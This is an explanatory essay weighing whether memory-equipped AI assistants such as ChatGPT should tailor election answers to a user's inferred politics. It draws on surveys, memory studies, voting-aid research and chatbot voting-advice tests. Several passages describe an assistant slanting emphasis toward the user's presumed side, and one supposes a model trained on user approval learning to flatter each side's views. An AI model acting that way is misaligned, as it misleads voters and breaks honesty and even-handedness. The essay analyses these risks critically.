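# Should AI assistants with memory tailor election information to a user's inferred politics?

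## How assistants remember users and what memory reveals about their politics

An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a program such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that uses a large language model to answer questions in ordinary language. Early assistants kept no information between conversations. Since 2024, developers have added persistent memory, which is information about a user that an assistant stores or synthesises from past conversations and uses in later ones. With memory, users don't have to repeat that they are vegetarian or that they program in Python. An assistant can also use memory to form an inferred ideology, a political leaning that the user hasn't stated but that the system derives from what they have said or done.

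People ask assistants with memory about candidates and ballot issues, but they disagree about whether a user's inferred ideology should affect the answer. Some want political answers tailored to the user, as restaurant recommendations are. Others want every voter who asks the same question to get the same answer. A middle position would let an assistant use only what a user has told it for the purpose of political advice. Which of these positions is workable depends partly on what an assistant stores and how it uses that information in its answers.

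### How many people ask assistants about elections

Current U.S. figures for the use of AI chatbots for election information range from 8% to 40%. The Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of adults had done so, based on a survey of 5,273 people in mid-October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Most of them had looked for information about candidates or issues. The 40% figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center and appears in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton University study by the Algorithms+Elections Project.

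Much of the gap comes from what the pollsters asked. Pew counted only people who were using a chatbot at that time for information related to the 2026 elections. Broader questions give higher numbers. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked 1,000 adults in April about using chatbots to inform themselves about politics in general, and 56% said they never did, which leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally. Other polls asked about plans. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a Change Research poll of 1,892 people in May 2026, weighted to match registered voters, in which 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. That is close to the 14% of adults in AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023) who said they were at least somewhat likely to use AI for information on the 2024 presidential race. The two polls covered different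 populations and different elections, so the similarity is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

The term "AI" also covers more than chatbots. Search engines now show AI summaries above their results, and *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of US adults come across these at least sometimes. Pew's figure a year earlier was 65%. Someone who looks up a candidate and reads the summary has arguably used AI for election information without opening a chatbot.

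The 8% is probably the better guide here, since the kind of memory at issue belongs to chatbots with user accounts. It still amounts to some 20 million adults. It may also be too low, because a person who asks a chatbot what tariffs have done to grocery prices may not think of that as election information, though the answer could well affect their vote. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew survey in which 49% of adults used chatbots, 42% used them to search for information and 13% used them to get news.

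ChatGPT is the natural main case because it is so widely used. In the same survey, about 44% of adults used it, compared with 24% for Gemini, 14% for Meta AI, 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude.

### From a remark to an answer

A language model does not change while people talk to it. The numbers that training fixed inside it stay the same from one user to the next, so an assistant can remember someone only by means of text. Software around the model keeps notes on the user and places some of them in the model's context, meaning the text that the model processes before it produces a reply. (OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, may also train later models on people's chats unless they switch that off, but this is separate from memory.)

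A hypothetical user in Texas asks ChatGPT in spring for a household budget and mentions rent, two children in day care and night shifts at a hospital. In October the same person opens a new chat, says the cost of living matters most, and asks who to vote for in the Texas Senate race. The question comes from the Algorithms+Elections Project, whose researchers included it among those that participants sent from their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms.

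The spring conversation first has to be saved, and OpenAI has twice changed how ChatGPT does this. The first method, "saved memories", arrived in April 2024, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of its newest memory system. During a conversation, the model can call an internal tool that stores a short note about the user. The tool was built for cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", but the model can also use it without them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows a chat in which the user types "I prefer work life balance" and ChatGPT saves a note to that effect. For the Texan, the note might record the night shifts and the day care.

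In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats outside that list. A background process the company calls "dreaming" reviews many conversations and writes an up-to-date account of the user, without needing a cue. Willison (2025) soon objected in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, and the unflattering term "dossier" is still used. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a rebuilt version of dreaming. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, which replaces a list of separate facts. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT successfully recalled facts about the user 41.5% of the time with the 2024 system and 82.8% with the 2026 one.

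When the Texan opens the October chat, the system has to select which remembered information to use. According to OpenAI's FAQ as of January 2026, ChatGPT always considered saved memories. According to the current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, it looks for relevant context in past chats when this is likely to improve a response, rather than searching the history every time. The page gives no rule for what counts as relevant. Rent and day care are clearly relevant to a question about the cost of living. It is harder to judge whether last year's request for a baptism reading is relevant to a Senate race, and the user can't see how the system decides.

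The selected text then goes into the context alongside the question. ChatGPT may also use remembered details to word its web searches, so the Texan's question could become a search for the candidates' positions on child care costs. The model would then draw on different web pages than it would for another voter, regardless of how it used the notes themselves.

OpenAI illustrates how memory affects the final reply with pairs of answers. In one pair, a user wants help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests Marina Bay, Chinatown, the hawker centres and perhaps the beaches of Sentosa. With memory, it builds the trip around wildlife parks and reliable air conditioning, and advises the user to skip Sentosa. Memory both added to the standard answer and removed things from it. Although this hardly matters for a holiday, a user who got the second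 reply would have no way of knowing what the first one contained.

In the announcement, OpenAI also says it scores memory by rewarding replies that correctly use what the system has remembered. The stated aims are to carry context forward, follow preferences and stay current. The announcement describes no test for questions where a remembered fact should make no difference, which may include election questions.

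### What users can see and change

ChatGPT users can read a summary of their stored profile and correct it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes an item less likely to come up but leaves its source in place. Some replies include a list of the past chats or notes that contributed to them. Users can also turn memory off, or open a temporary chat and pick the unpersonalised setting before the first message. To remove a fact for good, a user has to delete the saved note, the chat it came from and any copies in files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

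These controls are better suited to stopping mentions of an old holiday than to limiting the use of political information. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary can omit details and that the list of sources may not show every factor behind a reply. Its help page lists no switch for political subjects. A user can write an instruction to keep remembered details out of election answers but has to trust the model to follow it. The closest option to limiting memory by purpose is project-only memory, which keeps the chats in one project separate from all others. OpenAI's help page describes it as an option for people in health care and other regulated workspaces who choose to use the newer memory system. The Algorithms+Elections Project points out that even with memory off, the model can often still see the account holder's full name and rough location.

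Other assistants have comparable features. In 2025, Google added new personalisation settings and temporary chats to Gemini, and Anthropic added memory to Claude, starting with workplace teams. Meta announced that January that Meta AI would remember details from chats and could also draw on a person's Facebook and Instagram accounts, which may reveal much more about their politics than a request for a budget does. xAI added memory to Grok in April. Researchers know far less about what these assistants store than about what ChatGPT stores, because the two large collections of real memories they have analysed both come from ChatGPT.

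### What the notes contain

Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested copies of their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated them. Of these users, 65 had saved memories, 2,050 in all. The team searched the users' messages for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", and found an explicit request behind only 84 of the memories. ChatGPT had saved the other 96% without being asked. A keyword search will miss some requests, so the true share could be a little lower. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined a larger collection of 12,112 memories from 766 users and found signs of a request in just 0.6%.

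Of the 2,050 notes, 28% held personal data as the GDPR defines it, a broad class that includes names and occupations. Columbia Journalism Review overstated this finding by describing the 28% as sensitive data. A narrower class, special-category data, appeared in 151 notes (7%). It gets extra legal protection and includes data about health, religion, sexual orientation and political opinions.

Political opinions appeared in only 2% of the special-category notes, or about three notes in the whole collection, compared with 61% for health. They appeared in the memories of 5% of the users, or about three people.

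So small a count may be unreliable. The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model, to label the data, and its labels on the legal categories matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on average. The true figure could plausibly be ten notes or none. The data also cover only saved memories, not what dreaming has composed from the rest of a user's chats. OpenAI's policy may also have kept the number down. In January 2026 the company still told users in its FAQ that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details proactively. It now tells them on its help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it.

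Even if the count is right, it includes only the opinions that people stated and ChatGPT saved. A note that doesn't mention politics can still reveal a user's political views.

### Politics without the name of a party

In the United States, party support correlates with religion, education, occupation and place of residence. Political campaigns have long used such facts to guess the leanings of voters who never disclosed them. An assistant with memory has the same kind of evidence in more detail. Suppose one user has asked for a baptism reading, advice on storing a hunting rifle and help with an order of cattle feed. Another has asked for a vegan menu, a cycle route to a university laboratory and wording for a Pride banner. Neither has named a party or a candidate, yet most Americans would feel confident guessing how each of them votes. Such guesses would be right more often than not but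 still wrong about many people.

Few individual memories reveal much about a user. In Garimella's collection, only 4.2% of memories contained a location, 5.8% an occupation, employer or similar economic detail, and 3.7% something about family. But a user's memories can reveal more when combined, and seventeen users had eight or more demographic attributes spread across theirs. Memories also record what people want and believe, which may be a better clue to their politics than where they live. Dash and colleagues found this kind of psychological content in 52% of the memories, most of it about wishes and goals.

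The system may guess when it writes a note. In the 80-user study, GPT-4o judged that 77% of the memories restated or paraphrased something the user had said, 14% were logical inferences, and 9% were weakly supported or unsupported. When one participant asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is fairly harmless, but a similar one could misstate a user's politics. If a student asks for the best arguments against gun control for a class debate, the system might record that the student opposes gun control. Political vocabulary in a note can also mislead. One real note recorded that the user had "reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House" in a model the user was building, which is not evidence of the user's party.

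A model can also guess a user's politics later, while composing a reply. If its context includes a hospital job, a postcode and a baptism, it can infer which party the user probably supports, even if no stored memory names a party. I worry less about the accuracy of this guess than about the user being unable to see it, since the memory summary has no entry for them to correct or delete.

Memories can also be wrong because they are out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has flown home from Singapore and still gets takeaway tips for Singapore. Dreaming can correct that because a trip has an end date, but no date marks a change in political views, so an assistant can register one only if the user happens to talk about it.

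### Tailoring of topic and tailoring of slant

Memory could change the Texan's answer in two different ways. The first, tailoring of topic, is choosing which races and issues to cover, and in how much detail, to suit the user. The assistant has notes about rent and day care, so it explains what each Senate candidate proposes on housing and child care and leaves out property tax, which a renter does not pay directly. It treats both candidates alike on the subjects it covers.

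Tailoring slant means changing emphasis, framing or evaluation to favour the side the assistant infers the user prefers, and an answer can be slanted this way even if every statement in it is true. Here the assistant infers that a hospital worker with these concerns leans Democratic. It opens with the Democrat's child care plan, explains it at length, and gives the Republican's tax proposal one sentence and a caveat. If it had inferred that the user leaned Republican, it would have put the tax proposal first and added a caveat about the cost of the child care plan instead.

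The two are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Candidates put more effort into some issues than others, so an answer about child care tends to help whichever candidate has the fuller child care plan, even if the assistant chose the subject only because the user has small children. People's circumstances and interests also correlate with their party, so across many users, answers that follow those interests could lean toward each user's own side even if the system never infers anyone's ideology. The Algorithms+Elections Project found a small lean of this kind in real accounts and, in its preliminary analysis, attributes it to what the answers emphasised, since ChatGPT almost never told anyone how to vote.

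## The case for tailoring election information to the user

The Senate race was one of many on the Texan's ballot in November 2026. The ballot also included races for judges, agriculture commissioner and railroad commissioner. Despite its name, the Texas Railroad Commission regulates oil and gas and no longer has any authority over railroads. A hospital worker who works night shifts and has two children in day care is unlikely to research all of these races. An assistant that remembers these details can use its few hundred words to cover the offices and proposals that would affect that household most.

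Learning about candidates takes hours and a single vote almost never decides an election, so a sensible person may not bother. Political scientists call this rational ignorance. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) cites several studies in which less informed voters agreed less with the policies of the party they supported. Voters have even more to learn in countries with many parties. In the Dutch election of 2021, people had 37 parties to choose from, 20 of which were standing for the first time, according to *I Need a CAVAA*, a study of voting aids with a built-in chatbot.

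Even an answer written for everybody has to leave out most of what the candidates propose to be short enough to read. One meant for all Texans will tend to cover whatever the press covers most, so a renter may get a paragraph on property tax, and a parent may get nothing on child care. Since an assistant has to choose what to include anyway, it may as well choose with the person who asked in mind.

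This is a good argument for tailoring the topics an assistant covers, but it doesn't justify treating the user's preferred candidate more favourably. The case for tailoring slant rests mainly on autonomy.

### Letting people have the assistant they want

Adults choose their own newspapers, podcasts and political friends, even at the risk of a filter bubble, in which they mostly see information that fits their existing views. Readers don't expect a trade union's voter guide to give equal space to the union's opponents. If a user wants an assistant to present politics from a socialist or conservative viewpoint, a company that refuses substitutes its own judgement for the user's.

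Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took much the same position in August 2025. In remarks quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, he said the product should have a "fairly center-of-the-road, middle stance" and that users should then be able to "push it pretty far". He said users who ask for a "super woke" assistant should get one, and if they ask for a conservative one, "it should reflect you".

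OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), a policy post from the month before, is more guarded. It describes objectivity as ChatGPT's default, especially on topics with competing political viewpoints, and says users can adjust ChatGPT's tone and give it standing instructions. According to the post, these controls "don't change the facts" but do affect how ChatGPT communicates them. The post also says ChatGPT shouldn't simply echo a user's view.

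Keeping the facts fixed is a limited safeguard, because order and length alone can slant an answer, and both are matters of communication. The post's examples are a teacher who wants clear explanations and sources and a caregiver who wants empathy, so it is unclear how far OpenAI meant the principle to apply to elections.

Altman's remarks and the post both concern things that users ask for. The conservative in Altman's example has told ChatGPT to be conservative, but someone who once asked for a baptism reading has not requested any political slant. Advocates of tailoring could reply that few people ever open a settings page, and that a good assistant should anticipate unspoken wishes, as a friend would. That is reasonable for restaurants, but in politics the system may misjudge which party the user supports. Even if it identifies the party correctly, it may misjudge what the user wants,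 since a loyal Democrat might want to hear the best Republican argument before voting. Respect for autonomy gives OpenAI a good reason to slant answers when users ask for it, but can hardly justify doing so when they haven't asked.

### Voting advice applications as a precedent

Tailored election information is older than chatbots. Voting advice applications, which compare a user's answers to policy questions with the positions of parties or candidates, appeared in the 1990s and are now common in countries with many parties. In some countries, such as the Netherlands, up to half of the electorate uses some of these tools, according to *A Global Voting Advice Application for the US Election*. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education runs the Wahl-O-Mat, which drew over 21 million users in 2021, as the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall notes in Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political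 Advisor*.

For the Wahl-O-Mat, the parties first state their own positions on a list of policy statements. The agency's team then selects 38 statements for the public. A user answers each one with "agree", "neutral" or "disagree", or skips it, and can mark some to count double.

The agency publishes its scoring rule in the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung's *Rechenmodell* (2022). A party earns two points when its answer is the same as the user's, one point when the answers are a step apart (agree and neutral, for instance) and none when they are opposite. Double weight doubles both the points and the maximum available for that statement, and skipped statements drop out altogether. The party's match is its total divided by the highest total it could have reached. With agree coded as 1, neutral as 0 and disagree as −1, the rule in symbols is:

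match = Σ w(2 − |u − p|) ÷ Σ 2w

Here u is the user's answer, p is the party's answer, and w is 2 for double-weighted statements and 1 for the rest. Both sums cover the statements the user answered.

Suppose a German counterpart of the Texan answers just four statements and gives day care double weight.

| Statement | User | Party A | Points for A | Party B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
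| Day care should be free (double weight) | agree | agree | 4 | disagree | 0 |
| The state should cap rents | agree | disagree | 0 | agree | 2 |
| Defence spending should rise | neutral | agree | 1 | agree | 1 |
| Motorways should have a speed limit | disagree | neutral | 1 | disagree | 2 |
| Total out of 10 | | | 6 (60%) | | 5 (50%) |

Party A comes first. Without the double weight, the maximum would be eight points, and B would lead with five (62.5%) to A's four (50%). The single tick for double weight therefore decides which party this user sees at the top. With 38 statements, one tick usually matters less. In the agency's worked example, the user skips two statements and gives seven double weight, which makes the maximum 86 points, and four invented parties match the user by between 34% and 63%.

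ChatGPT's notes about day care could have the same effect as that tick, by giving child care more weight in an answer about the Senate race. But the Wahl-O-Mat user set the weight on purpose, and can remove it and see Party B take the lead. A ChatGPT user would have to ask again in an unpersonalised temporary chat and compare two long replies, which might differ for unrelated reasons. The published rule also protects the parties, because a party that suspects unfair treatment can redo the arithmetic. And people open the Wahl-O-Mat to find out which parties they agree with, while someone who asks ChatGPT when the polls close hasn't asked for a match. Hall wants AI companies to build a proper voting adviser, but argues in Free Systems that it should take the user's values "as declared, not inferred".

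Questionnaires have weaknesses that a conversation could avoid. Their wording and choice of issues can affect the result, and a voter whose main concern isn't among the 38 statements can't add it. Atkinson and Saproza point out that a chatbot's users can begin with whatever matters to them. They also expect chatbots to reach people voting aids miss. The typical user of a voting aid is young, well educated and already interested in politics, so needs the help least.

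### Whether matching tools inform voters

Voting aids are popular, but their benefits are less certain. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, pooled 22 studies with 73,673 participants in nine countries. The odds that people reported having voted were 1.87 times as high with a voting aid as without one, and the aids also affected vote choice, with an odds ratio of 1.44. The evidence that people learned about the issues was weaker, with a correlation of 0.09 and a confidence interval that just included zero.

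Self-selection probably explains part of the apparent effect on turnout, because people who seek out a voting aid tend to be those who would have voted anyway. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz found far smaller effects on turnout and vote choice, if any, in field experiments than in observational studies. *Do online voter guides empower citizens?* describes one such experiment, which followed over 1,000 Germans during the 2017 campaign and encouraged a random selection of them to complete a voting aid. It concluded that the widely reported benefits for turnout and vote choice should be treated with caution.

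Switzerland offers a different kind of test because its cantons received a matching tool called smartvote at different times. *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) found that smartvote had no effect on turnout but led voters to split their ballots more often, picking individual candidates instead of a party's whole list. No party seemed to benefit. This may be the most encouraging result for advocates of tailoring, because it suggests that a matching tool can change how people vote without helping one side.

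*Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) tested a chatbot that looked up passages in official party documents and used them in its answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In three experiments with young adults, the chatbot improved participants' knowledge of party positions and had weaker effects on which party they preferred.

General-purpose chatbots do not have such a controlled set of sources, but they may still do little harm. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a research summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that around one in eight voters turned to chatbots at the time of the 2024 general election, and that there was little evidence this left people less informed. Neither study was designed to test memory, so neither shows whether an answer tailored to remembered details teaches people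 more than a general one.

### How well chatbots match voters with parties

AI companies have been wary of letting their products recommend candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when users asked. But the models that Atkinson and Saproza tried usually named a party when pressed. Three research teams have examined how good such advice is.

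Atkinson and Saproza gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the positions of 6,022 voters in Germany's 2025 election on taxes, immigration and climate policy, along with how important each issue was to them, but not their age, education or usual party. The researchers then used expert ratings of the parties to measure how far each voter was from each party, giving more weight to the issues the voter cared about. Gemini picked a party closer to the voter's views than the one they had voted for in just over half of cases, and one further away in about 12%. The gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for those with the least formal education than for those with the most.

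These are the people whom advocates of tailoring most want to help, but the comparison favors Gemini because it covers only the three issues the model was given. The voters may have cared about pensions, Ukraine or a candidate's honesty. A stricter benchmark is a simple formula applied to the same three issues, and Gemini agreed with it for just under 70% of voters. When the two disagreed, Gemini often recommended the far-right AfD. It recommended the AfD to 29% of the sample, while the formula did so for about 19%, and only 15% had voted for the party. The left-wing party Die Linke got under 2% of Gemini's recommendations and about 5% of the formula's.

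A week before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a less favourable test, which compared four well-known chatbots with the voting aids StemWijzer and Kieskompas. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that one of the same two parties, the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, came first in over 56% of cases, whatever the user had asked. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), several other parties, including the Christian Democratic CDA and the farmers' party BBB, hardly appeared even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. Monique Verdier, the authority's vice-chair, said chatbots "consistently fail" as voting aids.

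The largest of the three tests took place in Japan. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, sent 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI during the last week of the February 2026 election campaign. Each profile gave a gender, a region and an urban or rural home, and nearly all added an opinion on one of 12 issues. The models had to search the web and recommend one of eleven parties. Opinions shifted the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, and demographic details by 7 points at most.

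When the opinion was left-leaning, all five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party, although two other parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held equally left-leaning positions on several of the issues. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the sources the models can read. Major Japanese newspapers block AI companies' crawlers, whereas the Communist Party's website is completely open and includes a party newspaper that models often classified as independent journalism. The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, since a link in a reply doesn't prove that the linked page caused the recommendation, and Gemini gave almost no links. In March, the flagship models of the same three companies and of Anthropic, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, showed the same pattern, so it wasn't caused by using older or cheaper models.

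Asking for a single name also made the problem worse by hiding ties. The Wahl-O-Mat gives parties with identical answers the same percentage, so a user would see all of them. In both Germany and Japan, the models mostly chose the correct side of the political spectrum but favoured one party there over its neighbours. This mistake is unlikely in a US general election with two main candidates, but it could matter a great deal in a primary, where all the candidates come from the same side.

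Demographic details had a small effect in Japan, which may reassure people who fear that an assistant will guess their politics from their circumstances, although gender, region and type of area reveal far less than months of conversation do. The large effect of a single opinion is more worrying for an assistant with memory. If a student used ChatGPT to prepare for a class debate and it wrongly noted that the student opposes gun control, that note could in principle decide which candidate it recommends. The note would probably count for less than the opinions in the experiment, because the profiles presented each opinion as the voter's most important concern.

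Whether the model answered also depended on the user's profile. GPT-5 Mini declined to name a party for 55% of the profiles without an opinion, 21% of those with a right-leaning opinion and 16% of those with a left-leaning one. If remembered opinions have a similar effect, one person could get a recommendation while another who types the same question gets none.

### Errors of fact

Chatbots also get basic facts about elections wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which Forum AI, which Hall advises, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. About 90% failed on at least one of accuracy, bias or choice of sources, which is a broad standard.

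Advocates can fairly reply that tailoring didn't cause these errors and that better data would reduce them. Free Systems suggests that election commissions or nonpartisan organisations publish party positions in a form that AI systems can query directly. When Hall asked GPT-5.4 how to vote in a Florida congressional race, it declined to recommend anyone, explained the election and offered to compare the parties' positions with Hall's values. Hall thought this a clear improvement on earlier models but objected that assistants still repeat campaign claims. Hall wants them to check those claims. If a candidate promises to make life affordable, for example, the assistant would look at the candidate's voting record and at what economists think of the plan.

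A tailored answer about rent and child care would be more useful to a Texan concerned about those issues than any general summary of the race. But tailoring also makes errors harder to catch, because reporters can check an answer that every Texan receives, but no one else may ever see a false sentence in one person's reply.

### How much memory adds

The case for tailoring assumes that people find a personalised assistant more useful. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 992 people who talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They discussed relationships, not politics. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions, much as an assistant with memory does. A second group's chatbot received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the control group's chatbot started afresh every day.

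Participants rated both personalised versions as clearly more tailored to them, but not as more useful. Usefulness ratings rose from session to session in all three groups, and personalisation did not speed up the rise. After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice. The memory version had nothing to remember at that point, so its instructions on how to personalise alone may have put people off.

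Usefulness ratings are weak evidence of how much someone has learned, and help with a strained friendship is quite different from help with a ballot. The control group could also explain their circumstances in each session, so the chatbot without memory still had plenty of information about them. Memory may help more when someone asks a one-line question about a Senate race and wants an immediate answer. Even then, the Texan could probably get most of the benefit of tailoring by adding a sentence about rent and day care, without any notes from the spring.

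## The case for giving every user the same political answer

Voters would therefore lose little if assistants left remembered details out of election answers. People who favour uniform answers think voters would also benefit, in part because such answers would be better for democracy and their mistakes would be easier to catch.

"The same answer" can't mean the same words, because language models choose their words partly at random. It can't mean the same text for the whole country either, since Texans and Floridians vote in different races. The workable version is a rule that memory should make no difference among people who have the same ballot and ask the same question. In symbols:

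P(a | q, b, m) = P(a | q, b)

Giving every user the same political answer means that, for a given question and ballot, what the assistant remembers about the user must not change the chance of any particular answer. An assistant could follow this rule perfectly and still be unfair to one of the candidates, as long as it was equally unfair to that candidate whoever was asking.

### A shared account of the candidates

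Texans elect a senator together and argue about the candidates beforehand. Suppose ChatGPT describes the Democrat to the hospital worker mainly as the candidate with a child care plan, and to a neighbour who keeps cattle mainly as the candidate who would tighten water rules. Both descriptions could be accurate. But when the neighbours talk, they will seem to be discussing different people, and neither can easily tell whether the other is misinformed or has just read a different summary.

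The legal scholar Sunstein (2017), in *#Republic*, worried about this kind of fragmentation well before chatbots. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Internet*, Sunstein thinks a healthy democracy needs both free speech and "shared communications experiences that unify people across differences". General-audience newspapers, magazines and broadcasters supplied many of these in the twentieth century.

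In *Shaking Hands*, a reply to Sunstein, the media scholar Michael Schudson agrees that a democracy needs common experience but thinks much of it comes from everyday life, where it may be growing. The two Texans drive on the same roads and pay the same prices for groceries, whatever they read. The old general-interest media also left people out, because a newspaper for everybody mostly covers what concerns the majority.

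Voters don't need to read the same news as long as they can all consult a common record of what each candidate proposes. Debates, campaign websites and the press still provide one. The need for a common record is therefore a fairly weak argument for giving every user the same answer while only 8% of adults, according to Pew, ask chatbots about the election. It would become much stronger if most voters relied on an assistant alone.

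### What a user would have wanted to know

The activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" in the 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. In one example, two friends searched Google for "BP" while the company's well was leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico. One got investment information and the other got news of the spill. Pariser stressed that people are alone in their bubbles, can't see them and never chose to enter them, whereas someone who buys a conservative newspaper knows it is conservative.

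ChatGPT's answer to the Texan shows how easily this could happen. It leaves out property tax because the user rents, but landlords can pass a tax increase on to tenants, so the user might well have wanted to hear about it. People can ask a chatbot follow-up questions, which they couldn't do with search results in 2010, but they rarely ask about a subject they don't know is missing.

Sunstein worries more that people will stop encountering those who disagree with them than that they will miss facts. In an interview with Harvard Law School, Sunstein describes how free choice lets each person create a "Daily Me" of agreeable material. Harvard Magazine reports Sunstein's example of judicial panels, where the gap between the votes of Democratic and Republican appointees was 10% on mixed panels and 30% on single-party panels. But judges on a panel deliberate together, so a paragraph from ChatGPT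 may have a much weaker effect. In the interview, Sunstein also declines to say that people are now more isolated from diverse views, since anyone who wants diverse material can find plenty of it.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes two problems that this debate often treats as one. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear some relevant voices, perhaps by accident, while people in an echo chamber have learned to distrust outside voices. An answer that never mentions the Republican's tax proposal helps build a bubble. If the answer mentions the proposal only to add that this candidate can't be believed on taxes, it comes closer to building an echo chamber.

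Nguyen argues that seeing the missing evidence can burst a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber, whose members already have a reason to dismiss it. A uniform answer therefore helps the renter who never heard about property tax. It may do little for someone who believes every mainstream source lies and will assume a balanced summary does too. An answer that took this distrust into account might work better for such a person, which is a point in favour of tailoring.

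### Differences that nobody else can see

In late October 2026, a week before the midterms, AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google's search engine, named Donald Trump as the winner of the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections but would not name a winner for 2020. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that a newspaper writer, Daniel Pearson, posted screenshots of the responses. Another writer, Charles Mann, found them hard to believe, so he typed the questions about a minute apart and got the same result from two queries that were "identical except for a single digit". Google blamed a technical gap in the system that checks election answers against news reports or historical records. Less than a day after the first screenshot, AI Mode was again naming Joe Biden as the 2020 winner.

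None of these people had access to Google's systems, but they could show that something was wrong because they could all ask the same question and compare responses. If AI Mode had refused only users whose history suggested they doubted the 2020 result, Mann would have typed the question, read that Biden won, and probably concluded that Pearson's screenshots were fake.

When every user gets the same answer, a candidate it harms can check it too. This is the best argument for uniform answers because it doesn't depend on accepting Sunstein's view of democracy.

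Even when answers are public, comparing them may not show why they differ. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, notes that reporters who connected through other countries got Biden's name while Americans got a refusal, a difference Google didn't address in its explanation. Molloy thinks a glitch is quite possible but points out that outsiders can't tell a glitch from a decision. A month earlier, Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, had reported that the Trump administration's America.gov chatbot answered some users' questions about 2020 and refused others. Differences like these could come from chance or from a rule about who gets which answer, and a few screenshots aren't enough to tell which.

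Professional researchers also struggle with this. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) compared the AI summaries that Google Search showed in a private browser window with those it showed to an account with a history of reading material sceptical of elections. Midway through the study, Google replaced many written summaries with plain lists of links. All 79 responses to the account came in this form, so there was no wording to compare. The links differed only a little. The account got an average of 1.9 links to state government sites and 0.8 to mixed or unreliable sources, compared with 1.6 and 0.7 in private windows that also showed only links. States United rightly treats the test as inconclusive.

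Advocates of tailoring can reply that a company could avoid secrecy without giving every user the same answer. It could show each user the untailored answer next to the tailored one, or give researchers access to both. However, no major assistant currently shows users both answers by default, and neither measure is needed if everyone gets the same answer.

### The machinery of microtargeting

Microtargeting means using personal data to send different people different political messages in order to persuade them. A campaign collects data on voters, estimates which issue or argument would persuade each of them, sends each group a matching message and tracks who responds. In a note on Brazil's 2026 elections, the free-expression group Artigo 19 (2026) lists algorithmic segmentation of political messages among the main challenges because it could deepen information bubbles and manipulate how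 voters form their convictions.

An assistant with memory already has everything that targeted political persuasion requires except a sender who wants a particular result. It holds personal data, can guess a user's leanings, and can write a different message for each person at almost no cost. It delivers that message in a private conversation that the user started and probably trusts.

According to Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, OpenAI bars customers from using its products for "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and it took no political advertising in this election cycle. Bernard presumes that worries about microtargeting led to the ban. These rules apply to campaigns and advertisers, but they don't cover how ChatGPT itself may use its notes about a person when that person asks about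 a Senate race.

Tailoring may also be risky even if the company isn't trying to persuade anyone. If a company trains its model on what users like, and users like to hear that they are right, the model could learn to give each side its favourite arguments without anyone planning it. The company's owners could also later decide to persuade users, or a government could pressure them to do so.

Banning assistants from using memory in election answers would make abuse easier to recognise, although they would still be able to tailor answers, because they would keep using the same notes for things like restaurant tips. If every voter with the same ballot should get the same answer, any systematic difference is evidence that something has gone wrong. A deliberate difference is very hard to find when millions of harmless ones are normal. The concern about microtargeting therefore depends largely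 on the concern that differences between answers would be hidden.

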